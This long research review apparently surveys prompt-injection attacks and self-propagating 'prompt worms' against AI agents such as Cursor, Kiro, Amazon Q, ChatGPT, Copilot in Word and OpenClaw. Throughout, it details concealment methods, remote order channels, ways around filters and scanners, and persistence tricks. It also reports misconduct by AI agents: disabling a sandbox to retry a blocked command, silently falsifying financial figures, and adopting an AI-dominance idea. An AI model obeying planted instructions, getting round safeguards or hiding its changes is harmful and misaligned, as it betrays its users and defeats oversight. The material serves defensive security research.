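*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes a flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54135, that Aim Labs discovered. Malicious text could reach Cursor through Slack, according to SC Media's *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say*. SecurityWeek reports that Cursor did not ask for approval when its agent created a new MCP settings file. The Hacker News (2025) says version 1.3, released on 29 July, fixed the flaw, but Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-31649 · Cursor · Cursor* (2025) lists every version before 1.3.9 as vulnerable, so 1.3.9 is the safer version to rely on.

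Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* explains that Amazon Q ran commands it classed as "read-only" without asking. One of these was a file-search command that can also start other programs, so the agent could start them without changing any settings. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes an agent that could edit files outside the project without approval. Its maker, Sourcegraph, had put the security settings in the user's private folder, which is normally a good precaution, but Amp could write there too.

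Amazon Web Services (AWS), which makes Amazon Q and Kiro, did not issue a CVE for either product's flaws in 2025. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), an October bulletin, says the Kiro attack required local access to the computer. In Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, however, Rehberger argues that the attacker's text could come from a tool or web service that Kiro consults. He placed his own test text in a local file, so his demonstration did not settle whether the attack requires local access.

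### Kiro in 2026

*When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, July 2026) showed that a web page could make Kiro add an MCP server and run an attacker's code. The page looked like ordinary technical documentation but contained instructions in tiny white text.

Kiro asked the developer for permission to open the unfamiliar page, as expected, but then wrote the MCP settings without asking and started the attacker's program. The program reported the computer's name, the username and the operating system to a server every ten seconds. Kiro sometimes warned that the settings had changed, but it loaded them whatever the developer answered. The attack worked within one or two attempts on both versions tested.

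In the published test, the developer asked Kiro to open the page and follow its instructions. Fishbein writes that asking for a summary would also work, but that is a harder case for the attacker because the user has not told Kiro to follow the page. The test is strong evidence that Kiro's approvals failed, but weaker evidence about how readily its model follows hidden text.

Fishbein reported the flaw in February, and AWS replied on 3 April that it had deployed a fix. She confirmed that version 0.11.130 was no longer vulnerable. AWS again issued no CVE. Its 2025 fix had required confirmation only in Kiro's Supervised mode, but Fishbein says the less restrictive Autopilot mode is the default for projects the user trusts. She also attacked a settings file in the user's home folder, outside the project. The 2025 fix may therefore never have closed this route.

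Even a confirmation prompt that works depends on the person answering it. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security showed that a web page could show a developer using Cursor a harmless-looking button that hid a command for the agent. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), one press of Enter approved the command. Cursor's sandbox, an isolated area for running programs, blocked the command, but the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, though nothing on the page had told it to. Cursor had already patched the flaw on 1 October.

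Some flaws in coding agents let an attacker's code run without the model having to obey any instructions. Amazon Q used to start any MCP server listed in a project as soon as a developer opened the project and activated the assistant. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* reports that such a server could steal the developer's cloud credentials. AWS fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-12957) in May 2026. Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes a flaw in four coding agents that let a plugin's owner replace it with malicious code, even for users who had pinned a specific version. A worm that used only ordinary software flaws like these would not meet the requirement that its instructions travel as text an assistant obeys.

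### Changing the orders after infection

If an assistant's maker trains a filter to recognise a worm's wording, every copy with that wording stops working. A remote instruction channel lets the attacker send new wording to infected assistants.

Suppose that a hundred assistants at the firm in the earlier example are infected when the maker deploys a filter that always catches the worm's text. R falls from 1.6 to zero. But each infected assistant also has a short memory entry with an instruction to check a web page for orders, and the filter does not catch that entry. The attacker puts a new version of the worm on the page. If the new wording works as well as the old, R returns to 1.6 and the outbreak restarts from a hundred cases. It is then very unlikely to die out by chance, which can happen when an outbreak starts from a single infection.

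In Rehberger's work on Amazon Q, text he planted in the victim's project made the agent download commands from his server and run them. He could then replace a harmless demonstration with a remote-control program by editing the file on the server, without changing the planted text. Rehberger had to disguise the download step because Claude, the model behind Amazon Q, had often refused to download files from a remote server. The computer ran the downloaded commands without the model reading them, so he could change them later without disguising the changes.

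Forever Security found a way to replace the model with an attacker's server. Claude Code reads instruction files that developers leave in a folder. Forever planted one that asked the agent to save a settings change, supposedly required by the company's network. The change sent Claude Code's requests to Forever's server instead of Anthropic's. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), Claude made the change about half the time. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, the server could respond in place of the model and instruct Claude Code to run commands outside its sandbox. From then on, the attacker would not have to persuade Claude, so better training of the model would make no difference.

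To end such a compromise, the victim has to remove whatever fetches the orders, which may be a memory entry, a changed setting or an installed program. The victim also has to replace any passwords or login tokens the attacker has stolen. Updating the assistant stops new infections through the same route but may leave existing ones in place.

A channel also gives defenders a target. GitHub could have deleted the issues that held Rehberger's orders for ChatGPT, and a company can block a server once it knows the address. The infected assistants would keep checking for orders and receive none. A worm that carries all its instructions in its own text has no such single point of failure, but it can't adapt.

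### What code execution adds to a worm

A hijacked coding agent has many ways to spread malicious instructions. It works with a developer's permissions, which may include changing shared projects, publishing software packages and logging in to company servers. Rehberger warned in his account of the Copilot flaw that an attacker's code could insert the instructions into other projects on the machine and upload those projects. Colleagues who downloaded them would then expose their own agents to the instructions.

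Code also copies text exactly, which avoids the paraphrasing that ended the outbreak in the example of the firm. Long, elaborate instructions therefore survive as well as short ones, and length can help an attack succeed. Forever Security tested a planted file, disguised as several pages of dull engineering guidelines, that told OpenAI's coding agent Codex to install a package. Codex followed the file in more than 90% of attempts but refused a short request to install a package. Most of the tests used a harmless stand-in that only opened the calculator, and Forever ran the real malicious package just once.

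The result is still a prompt worm if the agent does the copying itself, following the text and using its own tools to put the same text into another project. If the agent instead downloads a program that searches the disk, inserts the text and uploads the projects, as in Rehberger's later experiment *AgentHopper* (Embrace The Red), the copying no longer involves the model. Such a hybrid still needs an agent to obey the text at each new victim, so the agent's maker can interrupt it by fixing the agent. If the program can also spread with stolen passwords, it is a conventional worm that entered through an assistant, and fixing the agent will not stop it.

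An attacker who can already run code has little reason to leave the copying to a model, which may refuse or change the text. The most powerful exploits in this group are therefore more likely to lead to hybrids or conventional malware than to pure prompt worms. They could still cause more damage than a worm that spreads only in emails.

The developer's precautions also limit how far copies spread. Rehberger recommends protecting login keys with a passphrase, so that a program can't use them unattended, and turning on branch protection, which restricts who can change the main version of a project and how. If a second person must approve each change, they may notice the added text.

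The success rates in these disclosures also measure only part of what a worm needs to spread. The 90% rate for Codex is the chance that an agent obeys a file already in its folder. R also depends on how many projects the agent can change and how many colleagues' agents later read the altered files, and none of these tests measured either number.

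## Commercial assistants that copied the attack onward

Between August 2025 and July 2026, security researchers published four demonstrations in which commercial assistants helped pass an attack's instructions onward. These are the closest that published tests on deployed products have come to a prompt worm, but in two of them something other than the assistant made the copies.

### AgentHopper: a program that spreads through shared code

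For a few weeks in the summer of 2025, several popular coding agents had flaws that let planted text run an attacker's program. Johann Rehberger, who had reported many of these flaws, built AgentHopper to test whether one text could exploit them all and spread as viruses once did on floppy disks. He described it on Embrace The Red in August 2025.

AgentHopper spreads through Git, the usual system for sharing code, using the same steps as developers. A developer keeps a copy of each project, called a repository, on her own machine. She pulls (downloads) other people's changes from a site such as GitHub and pushes (uploads) her own.

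1. A developer's agent reads the planted text and follows it. The agent downloads the AgentHopper program and runs it.
2. The program searches the machine for other repositories and inserts the same text at the beginning of a file.
3. It records the change in each project's history and pushes it to GitHub with the "force" option, which overwrites the version there even if somebody has added newer work.
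4. Another developer pulls one of these projects. When her agent works with the code, it reads the text, and the cycle starts again.

The attack can still work if the second developer uses a different agent, because the text contains separate instructions for each product. Rehberger calls this conditional prompt injection. He had used it a year earlier in phishing emails that gave Microsoft Copilot different instructions depending on the reader's name or job title. AgentHopper's text made GitHub Copilot and Kiro turn off their own approvals, made Amp add a fake MCP server, and made Amazon Q misuse its file-search command.

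A text that works on several products can have a higher R, because R depends on the share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant. If a tenth of developers use each of the four agents, a text that works on only one can infect at most a tenth of the people who receive it, while a text that works on all four can infect four times as many, raising R fourfold.

The makers had patched all four flaws by the time Rehberger published. He had made the program ask for his approval before it changed any repository, so that it would not infect projects he wanted to keep clean. Some developers turn off approvals for convenience or allow dangerous commands in advance. The patches do not protect them, because an attacker would not need a flaw to run a program through their agents.

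AgentHopper meets the first test for a worm, since every new infection requires an agent to obey the text. It fails the second because the downloaded program makes the copies. This design gives defenders more ways to detect it. Security software can recognise the program, and GitHub could notice the same text appearing in many unrelated projects. The forced push might also attract attention if it erased a colleague's recent work.

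Rehberger had an AI tool write much of the spreading program's code and found it alarmingly easy. That is one developer's impression, but it suggests that writing the program was easier than finding the flaws in the agents.

### ZombieAgent: a server that sends the emails

Radware (2026) announced ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT, in a press release on 8 January. The release has a heading about "Autonomous Propagation" and warns of a "worm-like" campaign inside organisations. *The Promptware Kill Chain* also marks ZombieAgent as self-replicating, but the technical description in Radware's *ZombieAgent* does not support that label.

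The attacker sends the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the victim asks ChatGPT to do something with her Gmail account, ChatGPT reads the email, collects a set number of addresses from the inbox and sends them to the attacker's server. The server then emails the same instructions to each address. SecurityWeek also reports that the attacker sends the next emails after receiving the addresses.

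ChatGPT therefore supplies the email addresses, and the server makes and sends every copy, so ZombieAgent passes the first test but not the second. Radware's description is clear about what does the copying, whereas *Invitation Is All You Need!* did not specify this for its hypothetical Gemini worm.

After earlier attacks such as ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a URL it had received. Radware's email instead listed complete URLs, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen addresses by opening the URLs one at a time. To keep the characters in order, Radware made a separate set of URLs for each position, so ten positions require 360 URLs, not counting punctuation. A model asked to write out such an email might well make a mistake or shorten the list, but a server can resend it exactly.

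Using a server also has drawbacks for the attacker. A trusted-sender rule would stop copies sent from the attacker's own account, and the spread ends if someone shuts down the server. But while the server is running, the attacker can choose whom to infect next, for example by emailing only people at one company.

Radware also used ChatGPT's memory to make the compromise last. OpenAI had prevented ChatGPT from using memory after it had used connected services such as Gmail in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use Gmail afterwards. Radware used a malicious file to save a short rule in memory that made ChatGPT look for the attacker's email, by its subject line, whenever the user sent a message. Radware demonstrated this separately from the spreading attack, but an attacker who combined the two could presumably keep collecting addresses as new mail arrived.

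Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack four days later, and OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December. In its timeline, Radware also reports a "100% success rate" for an upgraded variation of the attack. It does not specify which variation or how many attempts the figure covers, so the figure can't be used as a rate of spread.

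### CopyPasta: a false licence that coding assistants copy

In an attack called CopyPasta, coding assistants copied malicious instructions into other files. Kenneth Yeung of HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, disguised the instructions as a software licence that had to appear in every file the assistant created or edited (*Prompts Gone Viral*, 2025).

The instructions go in a comment in a project's README, the file that explains what the project is for. The comment does not appear on the formatted page, so a person reading that page normally sees nothing wrong. The assistant reads the unformatted file, including the comment.

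Yeung put the instructions in a template project and asked Cursor to create a new project from it. In the new code, Cursor added a line that contacted HiddenLayer's website, as the instructions required. It also wrote a new README with the original instructions in a hidden comment. Yeung reports that three other coding assistants, Windsurf, Kiro and Aider, also copied the text into new files. Some interfaces may show the comment to the user, however.

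Yeung attributes the result partly to the standing instructions that make a model work as a coding assistant. Software licences matter in programming, and some, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require developers to pass on the terms with the code. The explanation is plausible, but he does not report testing the attack's instructions without the licence disguise.

Disguising the instruction as a licence may also help CopyPasta survive more rounds of copying than an instruction hidden in an ordinary message. People often summarise emails but normally reproduce licences word for word, so an assistant that treats the text as a licence may copy it exactly.

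The added line of code executes when somebody runs the new program. An attacker could replace Yeung's harmless line with one that steals data, and it would work even if the agent had no permission to run commands. Yeung considers this an advantage over the email worm Morris II, which he says fell short in practice because people usually check emails before an assistant sends them.

The same objection applies to CopyPasta, since many coding assistants ask the developer to approve changes. Yeung acknowledges that the attack is fairly easy to notice because it often alters several files at once, and that a developer who reviews the changes can stop it. However, licence comments are common in source code, and a busy reviewer may not read a comment that looks like one.

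CopyPasta meets the first two tests but not the third, because Yeung describes no second developer whose assistant obeyed the new README. Ten infected files in one developer's project still count as one victim. To infect someone else, the developer has to share the project, and the other person's assistant has to read it and follow its instructions.

Yeung mentions no fix for the copying. The makers would have trouble blocking it, because writing comments into files is part of a coding assistant's job and needs no special permission.

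### The Word worm, step by step

On 28 July 2026, Håkon Måløy published a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word, a product that reaches far more people than programmers' tools do. He called it one of the first public demonstrations of a self-propagating AI worm in the normal workflows of a mainstream office suite.

1. The attacker writes instructions in a Word document, in white eight-point text on a white background. Malwarebytes (2026) reports that they were in JSON, a format programs use for structured data.
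2. The attacker shares the document with the victim. The attacker does not need access to the victim's Microsoft account.
3. The victim asks Copilot to draft or edit something with the document as source material. Copilot strips out colors and font sizes before passing the text to the model, so the model reads the hidden instructions like any other text.
4. Copilot follows the first part of the instructions and changes the new document. In Måløy's test it halved every financial figure in a quarterly report.
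5. Copilot follows the second part and adds the full instructions to the end of the report, again in white. It tells the user about neither change.
6. Someone uses the finished report as source material for another document, and Copilot repeats both steps. The attacker's original file is no longer needed.

According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, the instructions disguised the copying as source tracking and the white text as formatting for readability. CopyPasta's licence is also meant to give the model an innocent reason to reproduce the text.

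The victim does not have to select the infected document. In one demonstration in Topfer's *Hidden instructions in the document* (2026), the victim only asked Copilot to write a quarterly financial report. Copilot searched the victim's online files in Microsoft OneDrive, found the infected document and followed its instructions. TechRadar identifies this search feature as Work IQ.

Automatic searching could make the worm more effective as it spreads, because each new copy gives Copilot another infected file to find. When someone asks for the next quarterly report, an infected earlier report is the sort of document Copilot would look for.

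The changed figures could also expose the worm. If Copilot keeps taking its numbers from infected reports, it halves them again each time, so they fall to a quarter of the true values, then an eighth. Someone would probably notice before long. An attacker who wanted the worm to last would choose a subtler change, or have Copilot copy only the instructions.

Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, wrote that he had often seen hidden white text, including in job applications, but never any that deliberately copied itself. CopyPasta had copied itself in much the same way ten months earlier, using hidden comments. Måløy extended the technique to an office product used by people who don't write code, and he showed the copied instructions working again.

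### Whether Microsoft has fixed it

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. In early April, Microsoft released a new version of the Edit with Copilot feature that blocked his original wording. That same week, he found another wording that worked. Microsoft opened a second case one day after he reported it, according to iTnews.

The second fix came on 14 July, when Microsoft upgraded the model behind Copilot for Word to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Måløy got the attack to work again the next day. He offered Microsoft two more weeks, then repeated the attack successfully on 28 July. He published his findings that day, 144 days after his first report, whereas researchers usually wait 90 days.

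The July retest involved GPT-5.6, a still newer model. iTnews writes that Måløy broke the fix "using" that model, which could mean it helped him write the new prompt. But Topfer and The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* report that the attack worked on GPT-5.6. If they are right, a newer model was still vulnerable, but the retest does not directly show how GPT-5.5 responded.

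In a statement to The Register, which TechRadar reproduces, Microsoft said, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher". Måløy maintained that two attempted fixes "did not close the class" of attack. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Microsoft's changes blocked the original prompts, but modified prompts still worked. The two claims could both be true if Microsoft meant only the original prompts. In its statement, Microsoft did not deny that other wordings work, and promised only to keep strengthening Copilot's safeguards.

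The evidence for Måløy's account is stronger for the early months than for July. Microsoft confirmed the original behaviour. It also opened a second case after he reworded the prompt, which suggests that it took the new version seriously. The claim that the attack survived the model upgrade rests on Måløy alone, because he has not published the prompts and outsiders cannot repeat his test. He argued that describing the attack in general terms would let organisations protect themselves without giving attackers a working copy.

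As of 3 August, Topfer had found no independent reproduction, no reported attacks on real victims and no CVE number for the Word flaw. TechRadar reports that a fix is in development but cites no source, and Microsoft's statement gives no date. For Måløy's Outlook flaw, Microsoft published an advisory that lists a fixed version and explains what administrators must do. Customers have no such advisory for the Word flaw, so they can't easily check what Microsoft fixed or when.

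Måløy thinks the general problem will be hard to fix because a model has to read a document before it can judge whether the document is malicious. By then, the malicious text is already influencing the judgement. He compares this to running an untrusted program to find out whether it is safe. A second model that checks the first has the same weakness, and according to iTnews, he thinks it would have to be about as capable as the model it protects.

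This is a good argument against relying on a model to detect every malicious instruction, but a weaker one for the claim that nothing can stop this worm. Ordinary software can check whether the text Copilot is about to insert is the same color as the page, without interpreting the text. Such a check would have caught the copy in Måløy's demonstration. An attacker could instead put the instructions in a footnote or make them read like normal prose, as Topfer warns, but then people would be more likely to see them.

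### How the Word worm differs from a macro virus

Word documents also spread infections in the 1990s, when macro viruses were common. A macro is a small program stored in a document to automate tasks. A typical macro virus ran when the user opened an infected document, copied itself into the template Word used for new documents, and spread from there to other files the user worked on.

Måløy's worm also travels in documents that people share for ordinary reasons, and the recipient has just as little reason to suspect a file from a colleague. But Smith points out in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* that the test showed no infection from receiving, previewing or opening a file. The instructions take effect only when Copilot reads them as part of a task. Someone who never uses Copilot can pass the document on, but can spread the hidden text to a new document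 only by copying it along with the rest of a page.

A macro virus therefore had more chances to spread, since people open documents more often than they have an assistant draft from them. It also made exact copies of itself and could do whatever its code allowed on the computer. The Word worm depends on Copilot to reproduce its text and, in the demonstration, could change only the document Copilot was writing. For a company, a false figure in a financial report may still be worse than a virus that displays a message.

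Word stores macros as code, separate from a document's text, so it can block them and still let people read and edit the text. It now does this by default for files from the internet. Microsoft can't block the worm in the same way, because the worm's instructions are part of the text that Copilot has to read. An antivirus scan may find nothing wrong, since the document contains no malicious program.

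Hidden text alone is a poor warning sign because, as Smith notes, it can also come from templates, accessibility work or formatting mistakes. Word's Document Inspector finds text formatted with Word's Hidden setting, but Microsoft says it does not detect white text on a white background. Setting all the text in a copy of the document to the automatic color usually reveals white text, although the automatic color is white on a dark background.

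### How far the copies travelled

The demonstrations differ in how much of the chain they covered. The table counts a hop only when one assistant's output became another assistant's input.

| Attack | What made the copies | Hops reported | What people must do for each new infection | Published success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHopper | A downloaded program | None by an assistant's own copy | Pull the project and use an agent on it | None |
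| ZombieAgent | The attacker's server | None | Ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail | 100% for an unspecified variation |
| CopyPasta | The coding assistant | None | Share the project, then use an assistant on it | None |
| Word worm | Copilot | One | Share the document, then draft or edit with Copilot | None |

Topfer describes the Word attack as a two-hop proof of concept because the instructions passed from the attacker's document to a second document and then to a third. Copilot read the attacker's original text in the first step and its own copy of the instructions in the second. The stricter count includes only the second step, so it gives one hop. That hop is the most important result in the group because the copied instructions still worked.

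One hop doesn't show how well the text would be preserved after five or ten. Måløy's instructions included making a full copy, and the second infection shows that the copy worked. None of the accounts compares the wording of successive copies.

The Word worm meets the first two tests. It has not met the third, because the published accounts describe infected documents but do not report that they belonged to independent users or different organisations. The Register, as Topfer relays it, describes another employee adding the infected report to their own work, but this is a realistic scenario rather than a record of a second victim. The researchers had good reason not to go further, because testing a worm on people who have not agreed to it would be an attack.

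All these attacks also depend on people. The Next Web stresses that the Word worm does not spread on its own, because each hop needs another drafting or editing step in Copilot. Neither CopyPasta nor the Word worm makes the assistant send files to colleagues, so a person also has to share the infected file unless it is already in a shared folder. Both are closer to viruses than to worms, and Yeung and Rehberger call their own creations viruses.

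But people constantly share and reuse office documents, so an infection that needs a person's help to spread would not necessarily die out. Suppose an infected report goes to ten colleagues, and two of them each use Copilot to draft a new document from it, which they also share with ten people. If Copilot follows and copies the instructions half the time, R, the average number of new infected documents each one leads to, is 10 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1. The infection can grow if the success rate is 60%, which makes R 1.2, but it fades at 40%, which makes R 0.8.

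These numbers are assumptions, but they show why the missing success rates matter. A demonstration needs to work only once, and a researcher may have tried many times before taking the screenshots. The other factors also vary between companies. Microsoft has more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, according to The Next Web, so at some firms 80% of staff may use the same vulnerable assistant, as in the earlier example. An infected report could also stay in a shared folder for years and end up in many drafts.

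Measuring the spread inside a real company would require a record of which documents went into each draft. Måløy suggests that Copilot store this information in the documents it creates, along with a record of the model's edits. These records would not prevent an infection, but an investigator could use them to trace one from file to file.

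## Laboratory worms and how far their results carry over

Måløy's Word worm made one hop, and he published no success rate. In a laboratory, researchers own every system they infect, so they can repeat an infection hundreds of times and follow it over several hops. But they also choose the software, the settings and the messages around the attack, and a worm may spread well only because of those choices.

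### Morris II: an email assistant built for the test

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, introduced Morris II in March 2024 as the first worm aimed at applications built on generative AI. Its self-copying prompt has three parts. A jailbreak gets the model to obey, an instruction makes it reproduce the prompt in its output, and a payload does whatever harm the attacker wants. Cohen and colleagues write this as

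G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

Here G is the model, x is the prompt, w and y are the ordinary text around it, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. When the model reads an email containing x, it produces the harmful output and repeats x, so the next model to read that output also receives x.

The worm reached new victims in two ways. In one, the assistant stored every incoming email in a database and searched it when drafting replies. An infected email did nothing until a later message caused the assistant to retrieve it. The assistant then wrote a reply containing the prompt and private details from other emails, and the recipient's assistant stored that reply. In the other, the prompt was hidden in a picture. The assistant handled each new email according to the model's output, and that output made the assistant forward the picture at once.

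The team wrote the email assistant themselves and ran it on virtual machines on their laptops, with their own emails. They used ChatGPT 4.0, Gemini Pro and LLaVA, an open model that can read images. They did not test the attack on existing products, to avoid releasing a worm.

A January 2025 revision of the paper reports a larger test. According to Matsuoka, it used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the energy company whose emails became public after its collapse. In one configuration, the worm compromised about one new assistant for every five messages that assistants generated.

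That rate is high enough that six messages would push R above 1 if it applied to every message an infected assistant wrote and all recipients used the same assistant. If only a tenth of recipients used it, the assistant would have to send more than 50. But the rate comes from a single configuration of a program that stores strangers' mail, retrieves it and replies without asking anyone. The Copilot that EchoLeak attacked stored and retrieved strangers' mail but could not send email. Matsuoka concludes that Morris II shows such a worm is feasible but does not show that anyone has seen one on a public email system.

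The revised paper also introduces a filter called the Virtual Donkey. In the team's tests, it caught every worm message and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. At that rate, if a company's assistants wrote 10,000 harmless messages a day, the filter would flag 150 of them.

### AgentWorm: 2,250 trials on OpenClaw

The worm in *AgentWorm*, a paper that first appeared in March 2026 as *ClawWorm*, attacks OpenClaw, software that people really use. An OpenClaw agent runs for long periods, talks through messaging apps and can execute commands. At the start of each session, it loads several text files that define its character and rules. The worm tries to get into one of these files, AGENTS.md, which contains the agent's instructions for startup and group chats.

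The researchers ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one computer. A relay program passed messages between them in place of a real chat service.

1. The researchers put the worm into the AGENTS.md file of one agent, Alice.
2. Alice met a second agent in a shared chat and urged it to add some setup steps to its own file. She could make three attempts of up to eight turns each.
3. The researchers restarted the second agent and checked whether it carried out the attacker's command.
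4. They sent it an ordinary message in a new channel and checked whether its answer passed the worm on.

A trial counted as a success only if the second agent changed its file, ran the command and passed the worm on. A third agent did not have to obey the worm, so the headline success rate covers one completed hop and an attempt at the next.

Alice could spread the worm by sharing a link to a web page, recommending a skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or putting the full text in a chat message. The team tested each route with three kinds of harmful command and five models. Of 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded. The rate ranged from 84% for agents running Minimax-M2.5 to 40% for those running Kimi-K2.5. Skills worked best, at 82%, against 55% for chat messages and 51% for links.

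Alice's first attempts succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 22% of the time, and the rate rose to 40% when Alice could try again. On a live service, each further attempt would also give the owner another chance to notice a stranger's agent asking for a change of settings.

Some agents refused to run the attacker's command but still passed on the worm. The researchers call these agents asymptomatic carriers. An owner who looks only for harmful commands would miss them.

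In all 90 further trials, the worm was still in the file after five restarts. Agents ran the command again in 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. No agent removed the worm on its own, but the test had no human owner who might have read the file.

The team also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops each. Each hop succeeded 96% of the time through skills, 86% through links and 74% through chat messages. The paper names Minimax-M2.5 as its default model and mentions no other for these chains, so the figures probably come from that model, which was the most compliant of the five.

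Chat messages did worst because each agent had to write the instructions out again. To limit copying errors, the infected agent asked its victim to paste back the altered file and compared it word by word with the original. The wording still weakened as it spread, for example from a coordinator's order to a peer's suggestion.

The 30 chat chains averaged 3.0 hops, or about 90 successful hops in all. At 74% success per attempt, that implies about 30 failures, or one per chain, so nearly every chain must have broken before completing its fifth hop. If the success rate had stayed at 74% throughout, about a fifth of the chains would have completed all five hops. The worm therefore seems to have become less infectious as it travelled, as in the earlier paraphrasing example.

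Links and skills avoid this problem because every victim reads the same stored text. But as with a remote instruction channel, deleting that text stops the worm from spreading that way.

To find out whether the weakness was specific to OpenClaw, the researchers tested Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework. Its scanner blocked the original skill every time. They rewrote the skill to get past the scanner, and the new version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. The two frameworks therefore share the weakness, but an attacker had to know about Hermes Agent's defences first.

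### A worm that crosses between frameworks

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) describes a worm that moved between different frameworks without such a rewrite. The paper covers three open-source frameworks, which it does not name because their makers had not finished fixing them.

The worm uses a feature often called a heartbeat. The framework wakes an agent at regular intervals and shows it a file of tasks, so it can work without waiting for a message. If an attacker's text makes the agent write the worm into that file, the agent reads it at the next heartbeat and posts it to a shared Slack or Telegram channel. Other agents in the channel read the post and save it to their own files, without anyone having to do anything after the attacker's first message.

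Zha and Wang wrote a program that traces how each framework moves text from files to the model. It found 31 files or similar stores that could carry the worm. Text from 26 of them went into the part of the context window that normally holds the user's requests, and text from the other five went into the maker's standing instructions. Agents obeyed more often when the text appeared among the user's requests, though Zha and Wang rate obedience only as "high" or "lower".

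They also tried to make the worm survive paraphrasing. One model proposed wordings, another summarised or compressed them, and a third judged whether the result would still spread. The optimised wordings kept more of their purpose than ordinary ones, but the paper gives no figures for the improvement.

The worm infected three agents in a row on each framework, and three more in a chain that crossed between frameworks. The paper calls this three hops because it counts infected agents. If that count includes the agent that read the attacker's own message, the worm passed from one agent to another only twice.

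Agents running GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed 100% of the time, but the paper doesn't report the number of trials. Both models were already old by May 2026. Zha and Wang also warn that a worm could compromise every reachable agent within minutes, but this assumes short heartbeat intervals, and the paper gives no measured times. The experiment is good evidence that a worm can cross between frameworks, but weak evidence of how often one would succeed. The test channels held only the researchers' own accounts, and Zha and Wang do not claim that every installation is vulnerable.

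#### The proposed defence

Restricting the agents' permissions helped only in part. Without permission to send messages, an infected agent kept the worm but could not spread it. Without permission to write files, it could spread the worm but not keep it. Zha and Wang therefore propose a defence called RTW-A, which looks for a sequence of events:

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

An agent writes an attacker's text to a file, the software later loads that file into the model's context window, and the agent then does something risky, such as sending a message or running a command. Each step may be harmless alone, so a rule that checks each permission separately can't distinguish the worm from normal work.

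RTW-A labels files that may contain outside text and blocks them from loading while the agent can take risky actions. When an agent reads an email or web page directly, there is no previously written file to label, so RTW-A allows the reading but then withholds the ability to take risky actions. It also locks the files that hold an agent's core rules and allows only entries in a fixed format into trusted memory.

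The paper proves that no attacker's text can complete the sequence under RTW-A. If the text comes from a file, the software blocks the reading, and if it comes directly from outside, the software blocks the risky action. The proof holds only if the software controls every reading and every risky action and never loses a label. The design also lets a person approve a risky action, but the proof assumes that the software refuses it, so the proof does not cover a user who approves a malicious message.

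RTW-A would also limit what an assistant can do. After reading a stranger's email, for example, a mail assistant could summarise it but would need approval to reply. Zha and Wang report that RTW-A stopped all their attacks on one framework without disrupting legitimate work, but they do not say how many ordinary tasks they tested.

### Mind viruses: spreading by persuasion

In *Mind Viruses* (August 2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied whether agents would pass on an idea because another agent had persuaded them to adopt it. They call such self-spreading ideas mind viruses. They produced them by a simple kind of evolution, in which a model wrote candidate texts, software measured how well each one spread, and the model rewrote the most successful. They used Kimi K2.5 because Claude models refused to write the texts.

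In the first experiment, six coding agents worked on a shared project for 30 turns each. One of them started with a mind virus in its standing instructions and could only send messages. At the end, a model read the other agents' memory files and counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly promoted the idea.

Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 took up a love of whales and began writing software to translate whale calls. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 adopted the idea that AI should dominate humans, but those running Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 did not. Some Gemini agents discussed "purging" colleagues who had not joined, although seriously harmful actions were rare.

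When the idea had to make an extra hop, with the infected agent able to contact only one colleague who then had to convince the rest, few of the others adopted it. The viruses had evolved in teams where the first agent could reach everyone, so selection favored texts that made that agent persuasive, with much less pressure to make the agents it convinced persuasive too.

#### Ten hops, and what survives them

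For the second experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved new viruses on two-hop chains. They built a simplified version of OpenClaw in which two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost their context, so a virus could survive only in files. The most important file was SOUL.md, a personality file that the software loads into every session and the agent can edit.

Some of the new viruses travelled ten hops with their message mostly intact, while others kept spreading but lost their original meaning. One began as a claim that AI agents depend on American technology and ended as a statement about the x86/Linux computers the agents ran on. An attacker's worm could therefore keep spreading after it had stopped doing what the attacker wanted. The viruses that kept their message often did so through an instruction to copy the text word for word.

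The team also evolved viruses that made agents advertise a cryptocurrency in a text file, secretly alter a programmer's files, delete a user's files, or install a program from an unknown source. All four spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The deletion virus presented its instruction as tidying up after a machine's previous user. Haiku had resisted every harmful ideology, but that resistance did not protect it from a harmful action with an innocent explanation. But a virus meant to steal secrets failed completely on Haiku.

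Agents that saved the virus in SOUL.md infected their next partner 55% of the time. The rate was 17% for agents that saved it in another file, mostly because they missed or ignored the instruction to spread it. Since 88% of infected agents used SOUL.md, the average was about 50%. At that rate, an infected agent has to meet more than two others for R to exceed 1.

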